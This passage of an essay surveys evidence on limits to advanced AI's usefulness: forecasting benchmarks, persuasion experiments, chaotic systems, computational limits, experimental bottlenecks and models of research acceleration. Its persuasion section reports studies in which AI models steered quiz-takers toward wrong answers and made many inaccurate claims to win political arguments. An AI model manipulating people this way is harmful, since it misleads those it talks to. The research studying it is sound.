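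ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, tests the first prediction. AI models and people estimate the chances of future events, so nobody can look up the answers. The institute calculates a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, and adjusts it for the difficulty of the questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 before the adjustment. In results published in October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, scored 0.081. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, which was better than the general public.

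Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right if that happens, because they predicted only that models would not gain a large advantage. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, an AI system built by the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants, ahead of most of the people who took part.

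How much forecasters can improve depends on how unpredictable the events are. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Better judgement can reduce only the second term, at best to zero. If every event had a true chance of either 9% or 91%, even a perfect forecaster would average about 0.082, roughly what superforecasters scored. If the true chances were 5% and 95%, a perfect forecaster would average about 0.048. Nobody knows the true chances, so we can't tell from the scores alone how close people are to the limit.

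The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has only last year's election result may reasonably put a candidate's chance at 50%, while someone with a good new poll may put it at 90%. A system better at finding or collecting information could therefore beat superforecasters by more than any improvement in reasoning alone would allow.

### Persuasion

Experiments on persuasion show a clearer advantage for machines over ordinary people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues recruited more than 1,200 Americans for an online quiz. Either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with each quiz-taker and tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz-takers chose the suggested answer 67.5% of the time with the AI and 59.9%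 of the time with a human.

Quiz-takers earned money for accuracy, so following bad advice was against their interests. When the AI argued for wrong answers, it lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points. This is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, because the human persuaders had an incentive but no special training, and the quiz-takers stood to lose very little. People might be harder to persuade if their savings were at stake.

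*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers then compared the participants' opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100, with those of a control group. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by an average of about 16 points. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more when given instructions on how to argue.

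Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in training computation added only about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a ten-thousandfold increase would add about 6.4 points, so returns to computation diminish steeply. Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. The models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, and nearly 30% of the claims from the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate.

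AI persuasion works much better on some audiences than on others. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models talk to voters before national elections. In the United States, a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters about 10 points. American voters had probably already heard more about the candidates, so a model had less room to change their views.

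Barak and Edelman's doubt that intelligence helps much in winning people over therefore looks too strong. But all the participants had agreed to take part and were paid to read what the models wrote. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a machine, distrust it or ask a rival machine for a reply.

### Uncertainty that thought cannot remove

In a chaotic system, even a perfect reasoner cannot forecast far ahead without almost perfect measurements. A standard textbook model of an animal population shows why. Let x be this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, and let next year's share be 4x(1 − x). Suppose a forecaster knows this rule and makes no arithmetic mistakes, but measures the starting share as 0.301 when it is really 0.300.

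| Year | Actual share | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

By year 10, the forecaster expects a large population when the real one has almost disappeared. Errors in this model double each year on average, so even much better measurements would add only a few years of useful forecasts. More thinking would not extend the forecasts at all, because the forecaster already reasons perfectly.

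An able manager could still keep the population healthy by counting the animals every year and moving some in or out before the population collapsed. Yearly counts limit the error to one year's growth, which turns 0.001 into less than 0.002 in the first year. This works only if someone has the means to intervene quickly enough.

### Problems that take too long to compute

Other problems contain all the necessary information but require too much calculation. A plan with ten options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible versions. A computer a million times faster can examine every version of a plan only six steps longer in the same time.

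Genewein and colleagues point out that adding computation to a brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess. Progress comes from searching more selectively. If good judgement narrows the ten options at each step to three, the 20-step plan has only about 3.5 billion versions, nearly 30 billion times fewer. Better judgement can therefore achieve far more than faster hardware, provided it doesn't discard the best option.

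*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives the growth in possibilities as a reason to doubt that any intelligence could work out the consequences of its actions in an open environment, since no physical computer could examine every combination of interacting variables. Genewein and colleagues accept that limits on computation apply to superintelligence too, but reply that these limits often concern the worst case. Good approximate answers may take far less work. For example, a delivery company can save a lot of fuel with a route within 1% of the shortest.

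Greater ability cannot overcome a proven limit, but it can show that a suspected limit does not exist. Mathematicians have proved that the time needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board, and that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how an OpenAI system refuted many researchers' assumption that solving 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, takes exponential time. The system produced the proof in October 2026, and a computer checked it.

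### Waiting for experiments

Mathematicians can often test an idea by reasoning alone, but most scientists also need observations or experiments. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* predicts that AI will have a smaller effect on sciences that depend more on observation, because researchers need experiments to choose between possible theories. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure is weak evidence about what AI can do in physics, but even a successful theory would have needed experimental confirmation.

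In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in a task, just as economists ask how much a factory's output would rise with one more worker or machine. The answer depends on what else the task needs. For example, an air force with plenty of pilots but few planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei lists several things that could similarly limit a very intelligent machine: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaotic systems, the laws of physics, and human laws and habits.

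A formula shows how much one such factor matters. If thought cannot shorten a share s of a project's time, and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(s + (1 − s)/k) times faster. The table gives the result for two values of s.

| Speed of thinking | 20% cannot be shortened | 5% cannot be shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times faster | 1.9 times faster |
| 10 times | 3.6 times faster | 6.9 times faster |
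| 100 times | 4.8 times faster | 16.8 times faster |
| Unlimited | 5 times faster | 20 times faster |

Yudkowsky's fast-thinking AI researchers would face the same fivefold limit if they spent 20% of their time waiting. Thinking ten times faster would make their project 3.6 times faster, and no further improvement in thinking could raise that by more than 40%.

Amodei replies that the share is not fixed. He expects a lack of other resources to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but thinks intelligence will increasingly make it possible to work around these limits, though not to remove them completely. For example, a cancer drug trial may take five years because researchers are waiting to see how long patients live. If they found a blood test that predicted survival, a trial might take six months. An able scientist could also choose better experiments and so solve a problem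 in two rounds of testing instead of ten.

Each of these improvements reduces s, the unavoidable share of the original time. Cutting s from 20% to 5% raises the maximum gain from fivefold to twentyfold, which faster thinking alone could not do. But these improvements may themselves require waiting. For example, showing that the blood test predicts survival takes at least one long study unless suitable records already exist.

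Amodei guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold acceleration, so by the formula, unavoidable waiting can take at most 10% of the original time. People who disagree with the forecast can therefore look for delays that would exceed that share, such as the years needed to learn whether a treatment slows ageing.

### How cleverer machines could raise the limit

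Bottlenecks also change as machines learn to do more kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Even with unlimited computing power, those tasks limit how much research gets done. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the limit is (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people could produce alone, where σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another.

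If the tasks cannot replace one another at all, σ is 0. When AI can do 80% of them, the limit is fivefold, as in the simpler calculation, because people can move to the remaining 20% and do five times as much of each task. Tadepalli's estimate of σ is 0.61, which raises the limit to about 62-fold. With the same σ, the limit would be about 366-fold if AI could do 90% of the tasks. A machine that learns to do the tasks that still limit output can therefore be much more valuable than one that becomes faster at tasks it can already do.

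The model covers only intellectual work, so it leaves out delays caused by a shortage of computing power for experiments. Wider ability is not enough by itself in the model, because a fixed number of computers spread over more tasks leaves less computing power for each, so the software must also become more efficient. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI research accelerated without any extra computers or people in 49% of cases. The pace of efficiency improvements was the largest source of uncertainty.

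### Kinds of ceiling

Both Ord and Genewein et al. list ceilings on advanced AI, but emphasise different links between resources and results. Most of Ord's ceilings limit how capable a machine can become. Besides the limits of chips, neural networks and training data, he considers the supply of energy and matter. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow. Progress could also stop much earlier if the first system to try improving itself had some weakness. Two AI systems that began in different ways might therefore stop at different levels, both far below the best possible.

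Ord also separates a ceiling on ability from a limit on how quickly ability can rise. He suggests that a round of self-improvement takes seconds if it redesigns the software around a model, months if it improves the model's main training, and decades if it replaces the most advanced method of making chips. If the rounds can't become shorter than some minimum, but each multiplies ability by the same factor, ability eventually grows exponentially at a steady rate. It could still become enormous before reaching a ceiling.

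Genewein and colleagues focus on six limits to what a machine could achieve, however able it became: physical laws, such as the speed of light; processes that unfold in real time; the time and energy needed to build things; missing or imprecise information; problems that take too much computation; and questions that logic cannot settle. Most of these limit how useful ability is rather than how able a machine can become.

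The difference matters when progress slows. If a machine lacks training data about laboratory work, gathering more could improve both its ability and its results. If it already forecasts a chaotic system as well as its measurements allow, further training would not help, but better instruments would. Someone who saw only that results had levelled off could not tell which limit was the cause.

Neither list specifies the maximum possible performance on any practical task. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell from the limits they list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a complete human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. The speed of light and the laws of logic would constrain any machine, whether or not it could do these things, so knowing those limits is not enough to predict whether it would succeed.
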